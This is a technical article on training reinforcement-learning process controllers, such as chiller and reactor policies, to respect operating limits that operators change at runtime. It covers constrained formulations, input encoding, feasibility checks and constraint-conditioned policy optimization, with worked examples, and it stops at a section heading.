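# Training learned process controllers to accept constraints specified at runtime

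## What it takes for a trained controller to obey a new limit

Process control keeps reactors, distillation columns, cooling plants and similar equipment at chosen operating conditions. A controller reads the plant's measurements at regular intervals and adjusts the equipment in response. It directly sets manipulated variables, such as a valve position or coolant flow, and through them influences controlled variables, such as the temperature in a tank. Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, short formulas that correct a setting according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A learned process controller uses a neural network instead of the formula.

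The network's policy is the function it computes from measurements to settings, and engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning. A training algorithm runs the policy on a plant, usually a simulated one, and gives each step a score called the reward. It then adjusts the network's weights to raise the average total reward over a run, or episode. When the total stops rising, the engineers freeze the weights and deploy the policy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews such controllers and reports successes in simulation, but a persistent gap between those studies and industrial use.

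Plant conditions change after a controller is trained. If a bearing runs hot, for example, the operator may want one machine held back until the night shift. A limit that an operator adds or changes while the controller is in service is a runtime constraint. A frozen policy will obey it only if it was trained to handle such constraints.

### Two chillers and a cap

Suppose two chillers cool a building. The first supplies u1 units of cooling and the second u2, and together they must cover a load of 3. Their electric power is u1² + 2·u2², so the second is less efficient, and both lose efficiency as their output rises. The first can supply at most 2.5 units and the second at most 2.

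Substituting u2 = 3 − u1 gives a power of 3·u1² − 12·u1 + 18, a parabola with its lowest point at u1 = 2. The best split is therefore u1 = 2 and u2 = 1, at a power of 6.

Now the operator caps u1 at L = 1.5. The parabola rises on both sides of 2, so the best allowed point is the one nearest to 2, which is the cap itself. The new optimum is u1 = 1.5 and u2 = 1.5, at a power of 6.75. The same reasoning gives u1 = min(2, L) for any feasible cap, with u2 making up the rest. The unconstrained optimum already satisfies a cap of 2.2, so that cap changes nothing and is called non-binding. A cap of 0.9 is infeasible because the second chiller would have to supply 2.1, which is more than it can. Only caps from 1 up to 2 both bind and leave a solution.

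A policy trained without any L keeps sending u1 = 2. Cutting that output to 1.5 before it reaches the machine enforces the limit, but u2 stays at 1, so the building is short of cooling by 0.5. Electricity use also falls to 1.5² + 2·1² = 4.25, which is less than at either optimum, so someone who checked only the limit and the power bill would miss the shortfall. To obey the limit and still provide enough cooling, the policy must also raise u2, even though the limit doesn't apply to it.

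An engineer could add that correction by hand for two chillers, but there is rarely such a simple rule for dozens of coupled variables with long delays. Cutting an output to its limit also works only for manipulated variables, which the controller sets directly. To keep a reactor temperature below 80 °C, the controller has to adjust the coolant before the temperature reaches that limit.

### A limit in the data and a limit in the weights

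The main rival of the trained policy, model predictive control, finds the new split without any preparation. At every control step it takes the newest measurements, simulates the plant some way ahead with an internal model f, and searches for the sequence of settings with the lowest total cost. Leaving aside a closing term for the end of the horizon, the problem is:

minimize Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ)  subject to  xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)  and  g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0

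Here xₖ is the state of the plant at step k of the prediction, uₖ is the vector of all manipulated variables, ℓ is the running cost and g is the list of limits. The controller applies the first settings of the sequence, waits for new measurements and solves the problem again. For the chillers, g contains u1 − 2.5 ≤ 0. When the operator changes 2.5 to 1.5, the solver returns 1.5 and 1.5 at the next step.

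A trained policy has no entry for a new limit. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy as an explicit function of the state with adjustable parameters, and the optimization is finished by the time the policy goes into service. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning moves some of the computation from control time to training time. The handling of limits moves to training time as well. According to Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, engineers in practice mostly express limits as penalty terms in the reward.

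Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) give a small example of that practice in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated benchmark plants. Their plant was a stirred-tank reactor, a well-mixed vessel with continuous feed and outflow, whose temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 K. They trained one policy only to track a concentration setpoint. For a second policy, they subtracted from the reward the amount by which the temperature strayed outside the band. This penalty reduced the violation rate for that band from 0.0727 to 0.0003. (They define the rate as a share of episodes, but if it comes from the 50 runs they plot, a value as small as 0.0003 only makes sense as a share of time steps.) However, the limits were written in the reward function, which is not part of the deployed policy. The deployed policy is a large set of weights, none of which is an upper limit that an operator could find and edit.

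Mayfrank, Mitsos and Dahmen (2023), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, tested what happens when limits change after training. In their simulated stirred-tank reactor, a controller could save money by cooling harder when electricity was cheap, but it had to keep product concentration, temperature and storage-tank level within bounds. They compared a neural-network policy, trained by reinforcement learning, with two predictive controllers that used learned models of the reactor. They had fitted one model to predict accurately and further refined the other by reinforcement learning for control performance. They ran each controller on about half a year of Austrian electricity prices, then changed the concentration bounds and repeated the run without retraining. The table gives the percentage of control steps with a violation.

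| Bounds on concentration | Neural-network policy | Predictive control, fitted model | Predictive control, refined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.24 | 8.84 | 0.22 |
| Relaxed | 0.24 | 4.41 | 0.13 |
| Tightened | 49.20 | 19.53 | 1.73 |
| Shifted to another product | 100.00 | 14.94 | 5.83 |

The policy behaved identically in all four rows, and only the bounds used to judge it changed. Its 0.24% in the relaxed case therefore doesn't show that it obeyed the new limits, and it did not use the extra room that the wider bounds allowed.

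The last column also calls for some caution. At one step per fifteen minutes, 5.83% of half a year is about eleven days outside the bounds. Mayfrank and colleagues expected some deterioration there, since the refinement had penalized any entry into the shifted range. Their optimizer could also cross a bound and incur a penalty, a common way to ensure that the problem always has a solution. Predictive control accepts a new limit as data, but how well the plant stays within that limit still depends on the model. The guarantees that Reiter and colleagues attribute to predictive control also hold relative to a particular model.

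Mayfrank and colleagues conclude that model-free policies cannot adapt to changed bounds and need retraining. This is true of the network they tested, because its inputs were the reactor state, the storage level and the electricity prices, and did not include the bounds. The conclusion doesn't cover a constraint-conditioned policy, which receives the current limit as an input alongside the measurements. How well such a policy uses that input depends on its training.

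Training a controller to obey new limits is worth the effort only because predictive control isn't always practical. According to Brandner and Lucia, its performance can drop badly when the model is wrong, and a model detailed enough to be accurate can make the optimization too slow to finish before the next control step. Evaluating a trained network is far quicker than solving that optimization.

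### "Never above 80 °C" against an average

A penalty in the reward raises the question of how large it should be, and no setting of it guarantees that the limit holds. Research on safe reinforcement learning therefore starts from a different statement of the problem, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states xₜ, actions uₜ, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, and a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c, a number charged for violations and kept separate from the reward, and a threshold d:

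maximize over policies π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over the episodes that π produces, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. When there are several limits, each has its own cost and threshold. The common solution methods weight each cost by a Lagrange multiplier.

An operator's instruction takes a different form. "Never above 80 °C" means h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every t, where h is the temperature minus 80. To fit it into the formula, an engineer might set the cost c to 1 for each step above 80 °C and 0 otherwise. The operator's limit of 80 is then part of the definition of c, while d is the amount of violation allowed in an average episode.

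Suppose an episode has 100 steps, costs are not discounted, and the cost limit d is 1. A policy that stays below 80 °C in nine episodes out of ten, and spends ten steps above it in the tenth, has an average cost of exactly 1 per episode, so it satisfies the constraint. It would still satisfy the constraint if those ten steps were at 95 °C, because the cost depends only on the number of steps above 80 °C and not on how high the temperature goes.

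Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) make the same point more generally in *Safe Score Matching*: even the optimal solution of the averaged problem can break the limit in individual runs. In their survey, Bloor and colleagues say the averaged constraint provides "statistical safety", which they judge insufficient for most engineering systems because these typically need the limit to hold at every step, both in training and in service.

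Setting d = 0 makes the two kinds of limit equivalent in theory, because the cost is never negative and its average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, a training algorithm estimates the average from the episodes it has run. A violation that happens once in ten thousand episodes may not occur in any of them, and the estimate will then be zero even though the true average is not.

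A third kind of limit, the chance constraint, lies between a limit on average cost and a limit that must hold at every moment. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes it from both. A chance constraint requires the temperature to stay below 80 °C with at least a stated probability. That probability can apply to a single step or to a whole episode, and the difference matters a good deal. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of violation, about 63% of 100-step episodes will contain at least one violation.

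The every-moment limit has a difficulty of its own, which is that sometimes nothing can satisfy it. Say a reactor stands at 79 °C and is heating up when the operator lowers the limit from 85 to 80. The coolant may simply be too slow. Li and colleagues treat this case by assigning each state the smallest worst-case violation that any policy could achieve from there:

V(x₀) = min over π of max over t of h(xₜ)

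If V is zero or less, some policy can keep the limit from that state onward. If V is positive, no policy can, and the sensible aim is to keep the overshoot small. Their training method therefore teaches the policy to earn reward where V is zero or less and to reduce the worst violation where V is positive. Because the method has to learn V from data, they still measure the finished policy's safety by experiment. V also depends on the limit, which is important for runtime constraints. A state that left the reactor room to spare under the 85 °C limit may make a violation unavoidable under an 80 °C limit. A policy trained only with the old limit has learned to act early enough for that limit, which may be too late for the new one.

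### How far a new limit lies from the trained ones

Even when training includes many limits, an operator may set one that differs from all of them, and the size of the difference matters. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a way to grade it. Zero-shot means without further training or trial runs once the new condition is given. In the survey's example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that training covered only separately. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the ranges that training covered.

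Limits on a plant have the same three grades and two more. For example, a chiller policy might receive L as an input and be trained on caps on u1 between 1.2 and 1.9, always at a load of 3.

1. An unseen value inside the trained range. Training happened to include caps of 1.3 and 1.4, and the operator sets 1.37. The right answer, u2 = 1.63, lies between two that the policy already gives.
2. An unseen combination. Training also covered loads from 2.5 to 3.5, but only without a cap. Now the cap is 1.5 and the load 3.4, so u2 should be 1.9. The rule u2 = 3 − L fits every capped case in training and leaves the building 0.4 short here. Two limits that training imposed only one at a time raise the same problem.
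3. A value outside the range. The operator sets L = 1.05, which is feasible but calls for u2 = 1.95, more than any capped case in training required.
4. A newly limited variable. The operator caps u2 at 0.8, and the optimum becomes u1 = 2.2 at a power of 6.12. The network may not even have an input for this number.
5. A new form of constraint. The operator leaves the level of u1 alone but forbids it to change by more than 0.2 per step. The best setting now depends on where u1 stood a moment ago and on where the load is heading.

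According to the survey, there is no reason to expect a standard policy to generalize correctly in the third grade, where the values are entirely unseen, and success would need an addition such as built-in prior knowledge or adaptation during use.

Bloor and colleagues used different algorithms to train two policies on the *PC-Gym* reactor, with disturbances that moved the feed temperature to anywhere between 330 and 370 K. They then tested both policies at 375 K, just outside that range. The policy that had done better inside the range reacted too strongly and caused a large spike in the reactor temperature, so the other policy did better in this test. The test used only one value and changed a disturbance rather than a limit, but it gives some reason to doubt that a ranking of policies inside the trained range will hold beyond it.

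The fourth and fifth grades differ in kind from the third. A cap of 1.05 is close to one of 1.2, but no scale connects "chiller 1" to "chiller 2", or a cap on a level to a cap on its rate of change. The survey ranks extrapolation along such unordered dimensions as the hardest case. An engineer can correct for a cap on u2 by swapping the names in the familiar rule, so that u1 has to supply 3 minus the cap. But fitting the rule for caps on u1 does not teach a network the rule for caps on u2.

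## Specifying the limits and encoding them for the controller

Engineers fix the number of inputs to a neural network before training starts. The policy can receive a cap on the second chiller, for example, only if they have reserved an input for it. They therefore need to start by listing the limits that operators are likely to add and working out which numbers describe each one.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* groups process limits by purpose, such as safety, product quality or environmental regulation. For a network, a limit's mathematical form matters more than its purpose. For instance, an emission cap may limit the current emission rate or the total emissions over a day.

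| Kind of limit | Example | In numbers | Other inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on a manipulated variable | Chiller 1 supplies at most 1.5 units | u1 ≤ 1.5 | None |
| Bound on a controlled variable | The reactor stays below 80 °C | T ≤ 80 | Current temperature |
| Rate limit | Chiller 1 changes by at most 0.2 units per step | −0.2 ≤ u1 − previous u1 ≤ 0.2 | Previous setting |
| Fixed value | A feed valve stays 40% open during a test | v = 40 | None |
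| Equipment out of service | Chiller 2 is off for repair | u2 = 0 | On/off status |
| Budget over a shift | Chiller 1 supplies at most 14 unit-hours in 8 hours | Σ u1·Δt ≤ 14 | Amount left and time left |

A fixed value needs no format of its own, because setting both the lower and upper bounds to 40 fixes the value at 40. Equipment out of service is harder to encode. Many machines have a minimum output while they run, so a cap of zero is outside the range that an ordinary cap covers. A stopped machine's sensors may also keep sending meaningless readings. A separate on/off input lets the policy distinguish this case from an ordinary cap.

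With a budget, the right action depends on what has already happened. Suppose the load stays at 3 for an eight-hour shift and chiller 1 may supply only 14 unit-hours, where one unit-hour is one unit of cooling for one hour. At its usual setting of 2, it would supply 16. Because the power curve is a parabola, spreading the cut evenly uses the least electricity, 49.5 units, with u1 = 14/8 = 1.75 throughout. A policy that ran chiller 1 at 2 for six hours would have to drop to 1 for the last two, using 54 units of electricity in total. If it stayed at 2 for seven hours, it would have nothing left for the eighth, and chiller 2 can't carry the load alone. To find the even split, the policy needs the unit-hours left and the hours left as inputs.

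Limits on real plants can be more complicated than this. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller for the chiller plants of two large facilities. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. One rule allowed chillers to switch on and off at most once every two hours. One temperature ceiling was a nested formula of minimums and maximums, built from other measurements and values that the facility manager could change. Software outside the network can evaluate such a formula at every step and pass on only the resulting ceiling. Compiling a complete list of limits is harder. According to Luo and colleagues, facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation broke a rule, but it was very hard to write down every rule in advance.

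### Which limits operators change

*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) provides rare operating data. It covers 48 hours on a refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, and compares the documented limits with the values operators had set. The unit's predictive controller had 58 limits. At one point examined in detail, eight limits were active and operators had tightened three of them, from 369 to 368 (about 0.3%), from 326 to 316 (about 3%) and from 195 to 191.5 (about 1.8%). (The paper's text gives the largest change as 1.83%, which doesn't match its own figures for the second limit.) One of the three stayed tight for 12 hours before the operator restored it. The method finds only changes that affect the optimum, so operators may have changed other limits as well.

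Vargan and colleagues explain that operators usually tighten a limit to steady the process during a disturbance and should restore it afterwards. Operators don't always restore it. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, recalls a cracking unit where operators had gradually clamped most of the limits until the optimizer had no freedom left. He calls this the most common issue he has seen with multivariable controllers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also describes limits "pinched in by operators" as not uncommon.

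By contrast, the automation society ISA describes updates to limits and targets as "few and infrequent". In a refinery example in the trade magazine PTQ (2022), a planning team reviews its priorities every week, and operations staff then slowly move the upper feed limit towards the new target. These accounts are compatible if changes are rare but nobody reverses them, so they accumulate. A policy would then have to handle many tight limits at once, even if operators changed only one at a time.

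None of these sources counts changes by kind, so they don't show how much more common a cap is than a rate limit. They also describe conventional controllers. Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control*, a product page for a neural-network controller, claims that operators constrain it to the bounds they want in real time, but gives no method or data. Without better records, it is safest to assume that operators may change almost any limit. Boder reports that most plants let operators change the limits on both manipulated and controlled variables, and that few lock any of these limits.

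### Turning a limit into inputs

In the *PC-Gym* reactor, Bloor and colleagues' policies observed the concentration, the temperature and the concentration setpoint, so they could follow a setpoint that changed during the run. They did not observe the temperature limits, which affected only the penalty. Adding the limits to the observation would take little code, but there are several ways to do it.

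The engineer can encode a limit on a controlled variable as the threshold itself or as the distance to it from the current value. For a reactor at 79 degrees with a limit of 80, the input would be 80 or 1. When the temperature is also an input, both versions carry the same information, because the network could do the subtraction itself. The distance is easier to learn from. If the temperature inputs are scaled by a range of 50 degrees, a gap of 1 degree is a difference of only 0.02 between them, and the network must learn to react strongly to it. The same gap becomes 0.2 when it is a separate input divided by 5 degrees.

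The distance may also help with thresholds absent from training, since the controller will have trained on 2-degree gaps below other limits. It still needs the temperature itself as an input, because reactions speed up with temperature. If the reaction gives off heat, a 2-degree gap at 90 °C may leave less time to respond than the same gap at 70 °C.

For a manipulated variable, it is usually better to give the network the threshold itself than the distance from the last setting to the threshold. For example, the best setting for chiller 1 is min(2, L), which depends directly on the threshold L. If the network received only the distance, it would have to add the last setting back to recover L.

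Thresholds need the same scaling as the variables they limit. Bloor and colleagues scale a variable z in their reward as (z − zmin)/(zmax − zmin), which maps its range onto 0 to 1. If the engineer scales a reading and its limit with the same formula, the two inputs are equal exactly when the reading is at the limit. This fails if the reading and limit are in different units, and Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limit definitions. The software also shouldn't clip a threshold to the range used in training. If that range began at 1.2, a cap of 1.05 would reach the policy as 1.2, and the policy would break the cap without any warning.

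When there is no limit, the input still needs a value. The simplest choice is a loose one. Chiller 1 can never exceed 2.5, so a cap of 2.5 means the same as no cap. An arbitrary large number such as 1,000 would be a mistake, because it would be 400 after scaling, far larger than any other input. A controlled variable may have no natural loosest value, in which case an on/off flag is clearer. Using both is safer still, with a loose threshold whenever the flag is off. If the threshold were 0 instead, a network that had not learned to use the flag properly might treat the 0 as the strictest possible cap.

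The engineer must also choose between fixed slots and a list. With fixed slots, every possible limit has its own inputs. This is easy to build, but the 58 limits of the cracking unit would need 116 inputs with flags, and a limit that nobody foresaw would have no slot. A list has one entry for each active limit, giving the variable, the direction and the threshold. The network processes every entry with the same weights and combines the results, so the list can have any length. Even so, an entry that names chiller 2 is of little use if no entry in training ever did. (Some policies take the operator's instruction as a sentence instead of numbers.)

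Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulator that has to represent plants with different equipment. It pads the policy's inputs to a maximum size and adds a mask, a row of flags marking which entries are in use. The inputs also include whether a limit has been violated, though this is less useful than the distance to the limit because it gives no warning beforehand. They trained each policy on one task with fixed limits, so the results don't show whether a policy can learn to use such inputs when the limits change.

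For the two chillers, suppose that u1 has just received a cap of 1.5 and u2 has none. The last settings were 2 and 1. Dividing the load by the combined capacity of 4.5, and each chiller's numbers by its own maximum, gives this input vector:

(load, last u1, last u2, cap on u1, flag for u1, cap on u2, flag for u2) = (0.67, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 1, 1, 0)

The correct output is u1 = 1.5 and u2 = 1.5. If the operator had instead capped u2 at 0.8 and left u1 free, the last four entries would be (1, 0, 0.4, 1).

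A reserved slot also has to be used during training. If no training episode caps u2, the flag for u2 is always 0, and its weights normally keep their random starting values because training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. When an operator first switches the flag on, it adds an arbitrary amount to the network's calculation.

### Limits that leave no solution

A policy network always returns settings, even when no settings can satisfy the limits. Engineers therefore need to work out before training which limits are feasible. For the chillers at a load of 3, a cap on u1 must be at least 1, since u2 can't exceed 2, and a cap on u2 must be at least 0.5, since u1 can't exceed 2.5. These minimums rise with the load, so a cap of 1.2 on u1 is feasible at a load of 3 but not if the load rises to 3.4 in the afternoon, when u1 must be at least 1.4. Engineers need to check each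 cap against every load expected while it applies.

Limits that are feasible singly can be infeasible jointly. With a cap of 1.2 on u1 alone, chiller 2 supplies the other 1.8. A cap of 1.5 on u2 alone changes nothing, because chiller 2 normally supplies only 1. With both caps, the chillers supply at most 2.7 and the building is short of cooling. If L1 and L2 are the two caps, the full condition at a load of 3 is:

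L1 ≥ 1,  L2 ≥ 0.5  and  L1 + L2 ≥ 3

If L1 ranges from 1 to 2.5 and L2 from 0.5 to 2, the pairs in which each cap is feasible on its own fill a square on a graph of L2 against L1, and the line L1 + L2 = 3 is a diagonal of that square. An engineer who sampled both caps independently and uniformly from those ranges would get an infeasible pair half of the time.

For a larger plant, an optimizer can do this check. The engineer gives each limit a slack variable, the amount by which a solution may exceed it, and has the optimizer minimize the total slack. If the minimum is zero, the limits are jointly feasible. Vargan and colleagues use slack variables in their model of the cracking unit, and the solvers they tried took between 0.013 and 0.138 seconds per problem. At 0.013 seconds each, checking 100,000 sets of limits would take about 22 minutes. Their model covers only steady operation, so a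 check of this type shows whether the plant can settle within the limits, but not whether it can get there without crossing one.

Luo and colleagues ran into joint infeasibility on a real plant. Their controller generated candidate settings, discarded those that broke a limit or that its model predicted would break one, and picked from the rest without using a policy network. Sometimes no candidates were left, and they had to trace the conflict and fix the limits with Trane, which supplied the building management system. They also found that the existing rule-based controller sometimes took actions that the learned controller would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. An empty candidate list makes a conflict visible, but a policy network outputs settings even when none satisfy the limits, so it needs a separate check that can refuse an infeasible request.

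Commercial predictive controllers resolve such conflicts by never violating limits on manipulated variables and giving up the less important limits on controlled variables until a solution exists, according to *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues. A policy's training needs a similar ranking. Otherwise, the penalty sizes the engineer happened to choose will determine which limit the policy breaks in a conflict. Chervonyi and colleagues encode part of such a ranking by giving each limited variable four numbers, which define a soft range inside a hard one. Crossing a hard limit ends the training episode, while crossing a soft one can reduce the reward.

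Feasible limits can also have effects that the operator didn't intend. In a small example by Elnawawi and colleagues with two manipulated variables, tightening a limit cuts off the most profitable corner of the feasible region. The best remaining corner lies on the other side of the current operating point, so the best move for one variable changes from an increase to a decrease. If that variable is the feed rate, the new limit reduces production.

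### Time to comply with a new limit

A reactor at 79 °C violates a new limit of 75 °C as soon as the operator enters the limit. The specification therefore has to include a transition period for the policy to bring the plant within the new limit. The operator has to agree to this period because the reactor will be above 75 °C for part of it.

Suppose the limit drops from 85 °C to 75 °C while the reactor is at 79 °C. Extra cooling takes two minutes to have any effect and then lowers the temperature by at most 0.5 °C per minute, so the reactor needs at least 10 minutes to reach 75 °C. The engineer might allow 12 minutes and lower the limit steadily from 85 to 75 °C over that time. A policy that cools at the full rate from the start will stay below the limit throughout.

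If the policy receives only the current ceiling, it may start cooling too late. The ceiling takes about seven minutes to fall to the reactor's temperature of 79 °C. If cooling starts only then, the reactor stays at 79 °C for two more minutes while the ceiling drops below it. The policy should therefore also receive the final limit and the time left in the transition. The time since the change can replace the time left only if every transition has the same length.

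The moving ceiling is also a fairer basis for penalties in training. If the engineer counted time above 75 °C as a violation from the first minute, even the best possible policy would accumulate about 10 minutes of violations, and its advantage over a slow policy would be harder to see.

A limit on a manipulated variable needs no transition if the equipment can comply in one step. With a rate limit of 0.2 per step, however, chiller 1 needs three steps to go from 2 to 1.5. The two-hour switching rule that Luo and colleagues describe could cause a much longer delay if a new limit required the plant to switch off a chiller that had just started.

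## Making the limit an input to the policy

The chiller input vector ends with two caps and their flags, so a policy that takes it as input is constraint-conditioned. Researchers first worked out how to train policies to reach goals supplied as an extra input, and only later how to train them to stay within limits supplied the same way.

### Goals as inputs

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function alongside the policy. It estimates how much reward the controller can still collect from a state s or, when written Q(s, a), how much it can collect if it takes action a first. (Control engineers write x and u for the state and action.) An ordinary value function covers a single goal, so its estimates become wrong when the goal changes and the rewards change with it.

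In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal g as a second input to the value function, so that one function V(s, g) covers many goals. The simplest design concatenates the state and goal into one vector and feeds it to a single network. They also tried two networks, one converting the state into a short vector φ(s) and the other converting the goal into a vector ψ(g) of the same length. The value is the dot product φ(s)·ψ(g). To train this version, they put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They calculated row and column vectors whose dot products reproduced the table, then fitted the two networks to those vectors. In a small simulated maze, this was about ten times faster than fitting a network to the values directly.

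After training on a random half of the goals in a maze, the function also gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze where every training goal lay in the first three rooms, the resulting policy scored 24%, give or take 8, on goals in the fourth room, on a scale from 0% for random movement to 100% for the best possible route. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) write in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that this type of generalization relies on the network's ability to interpolate.

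*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) appends the goal to the policy's input and addresses a different difficulty, learning from a reward that is −1 at every step until the policy reaches the goal. An untrained policy almost never reaches it, so episodes score equally badly and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The paper's method stores each episode a second time, replacing its goal with one the episode did reach. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy takes but not what those actions do. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm, a standard algorithm solved none without the relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The trained policies also worked on a physical arm without further training.

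A temperature limit doesn't change how a reactor responds to coolant either, so engineers can relabel limits in the same way. An episode that peaked at 83 °C violates a limit of 82 °C and satisfies a limit of 84 °C, and the training software can score one simulated run against both. Relabeling helps less with limits than with goals, because a run that reached a goal demonstrates how to reach it, but a run that peaked at 70 °C satisfies a limit of 80 °C without showing how to get the most production within that limit.

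In process control, the usual goal is a setpoint. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) writes the policy as u = g(x, y_ref), where y_ref is the desired value of the controlled variable. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* lists several applications. In one, a controller tracks multiple setpoints at once in a mixed microbial culture. Another application uses a goal-conditioned value function as the terminal term in predictive control.

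These policies also have trouble outside their training range. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) compares two policies on a simulated process, starting with a setpoint outside that range. The ordinary policy tracked this setpoint poorly, while a policy that adjusted the settings of a built-in PID controller adapted better. The PID controller probably explains much of the difference, because it keeps correcting as long as an error remains, whether or not the setpoint appeared in training.

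### Where a limit differs from a goal

A new setpoint nearly always changes the best action, but a new limit changes it only when the limit binds. The best setting for chiller 1 is u1 = min(2, L), which equals the cap L until L reaches 2 and then stays at 2. If training draws caps uniformly from 1 to 2.5, the cap is above 2 in a third of the episodes, and there a policy that ignores L gets the same reward as one that uses it. For a temperature limit that matters only during rare disturbances, this may be true of nearly all episodes.

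The training signal is also weaker. In a test on the simulated reactor, Bloor and colleagues rewarded one policy according to its absolute distance from the setpoint. This gave it useful feedback at every step, and it tracked well. They rewarded another policy only when it came within 0.003 of the setpoint, which made learning harder. A violation penalty has the same weakness because it is zero in every episode that stays within the limit.

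The corner at L = 2 causes another problem. Suppose a policy has learned the correct settings for caps of 1.5 and 2.5, u1 = 1.5 and u1 = 2, and follows a straight line through them for every other cap. At a cap of 2 it gives 1.75, which is allowed but raises the power from 6 to 6.19. At a cap of 1 it gives 1.25, which breaks the cap. Because the true curve bends downwards, the line is too cautious between the two training caps and unsafe below them. A neural network won't follow an exact straight line, but good results between the training caps are still weak evidence about tighter ones.

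### Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization

Yao, Liu and colleagues applied conditioning to the constrained Markov decision process in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their policy π(a|s, ε) gives the probability of each action a in state s when the threshold on expected cost is ε, written d in the earlier formula. They aim to train a single policy that solves the constrained problem for every ε in a chosen range, using data collected at only a few values of ε.

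The method has two value functions, Q_r for future reward and Q_c for future cost, and splits each into two parts:

Q(s, a|ε) = ψ(s, a)·z(ε)

This is the two-network design of Schaul and colleagues with a threshold instead of a goal. The vector ψ describes the situation and the action, and z describes the effect of the threshold. Once trained, the networks can estimate the reward and cost of an action under a threshold that never appeared in training.

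The accuracy of that estimate depends on how smoothly values change with ε. Suppose the best unconstrained policy for a task has an expected cost of 50 per episode. With a threshold ε below 50, the best policy has an expected cost of ε. Above 50, the threshold no longer binds and the cost stays at 50. Training at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 yields costs of 20, 40 and 50. A parabola fitted to these points gives 31.25 at a threshold of 30, where the true cost is 30, and 46.25 at 50, where it is 50. At a threshold of 10, outside the training range, the parabola gives 6.25 instead of 10. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because the algorithm then accepts actions whose expected cost exceeds the threshold.

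With both value functions available, each update of the policy has two steps. The first takes one threshold at a time and calculates a target, an improved set of action probabilities q. The target should have the highest possible expected reward while its expected cost stays within ε and its probabilities stay close to those of the current policy. This problem has an explicit solution:

q(a|s, ε) ∝ π(a|s, ε) · exp[(Q_r − λQ_c)/η]

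Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier that weights the cost, and η controls how far the target may move from the current policy. A small convex optimization, which solvers handle reliably, gives both values for each threshold.

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to choose action A, with a future reward of 10 and a future cost of 30, or action B, with a reward of 8 and a cost of 10. For simplicity, η is fixed at 2. With λ = 0, the formula gives A a probability of 73%, for an expected cost of 24.6, so any threshold above 24.6 leaves the target unchanged. A threshold of 20 requires λ = 0.1, which lowers A's probability to 50%. A threshold of 15 requires λ = 0.21, which lowers it to 25%. Even then, a quarter of the choices are A, with an expected cost of twice the threshold. The constraint allows this because it limits only the average cost.

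In the second step, the policy network learns to imitate the targets for all the chosen thresholds. This is ordinary supervised learning, with a restriction on how much the policy may change per update. The first step needs only the two value functions and a number for ε, so it can produce a target for a threshold of 50 even if no episode ran with that threshold. Errors in the value estimates carry over to the targets.

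Yao and colleagues also derive a bound on violations at untrained thresholds. With N training thresholds and a chosen confidence level, it has this form:

expected cost − ε ≤ C · B(p) · σK√M / N^β(p)

C depends on the confidence level, M is the length of the vectors ψ and z, and K is the largest magnitude an entry of ψ for the cost can have. The polynomial degree p determines B and β. The bound shrinks as training uses more thresholds. If β = 1, for instance, doubling N would halve the bound.

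The bound holds only under several assumptions. The value functions for the best policy must split exactly into ψ and z. Each entry of z must be a polynomial in ε of degree p, plus random error with a spread of at most σ. A polynomial of low degree can't reproduce the corner in the example above. The training thresholds must be evenly spaced over an interval, and the new threshold must lie inside that interval. An engineer can choose the spacing but can't measure σ without already knowing the best policy. The formula also omits how closely the policy network imitates its targets, and it limits expected cost rather than the cost of any single run. It is therefore more useful as an argument for adding training thresholds than as a safety margin for a particular plant.

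### Three training thresholds and thirteen tests

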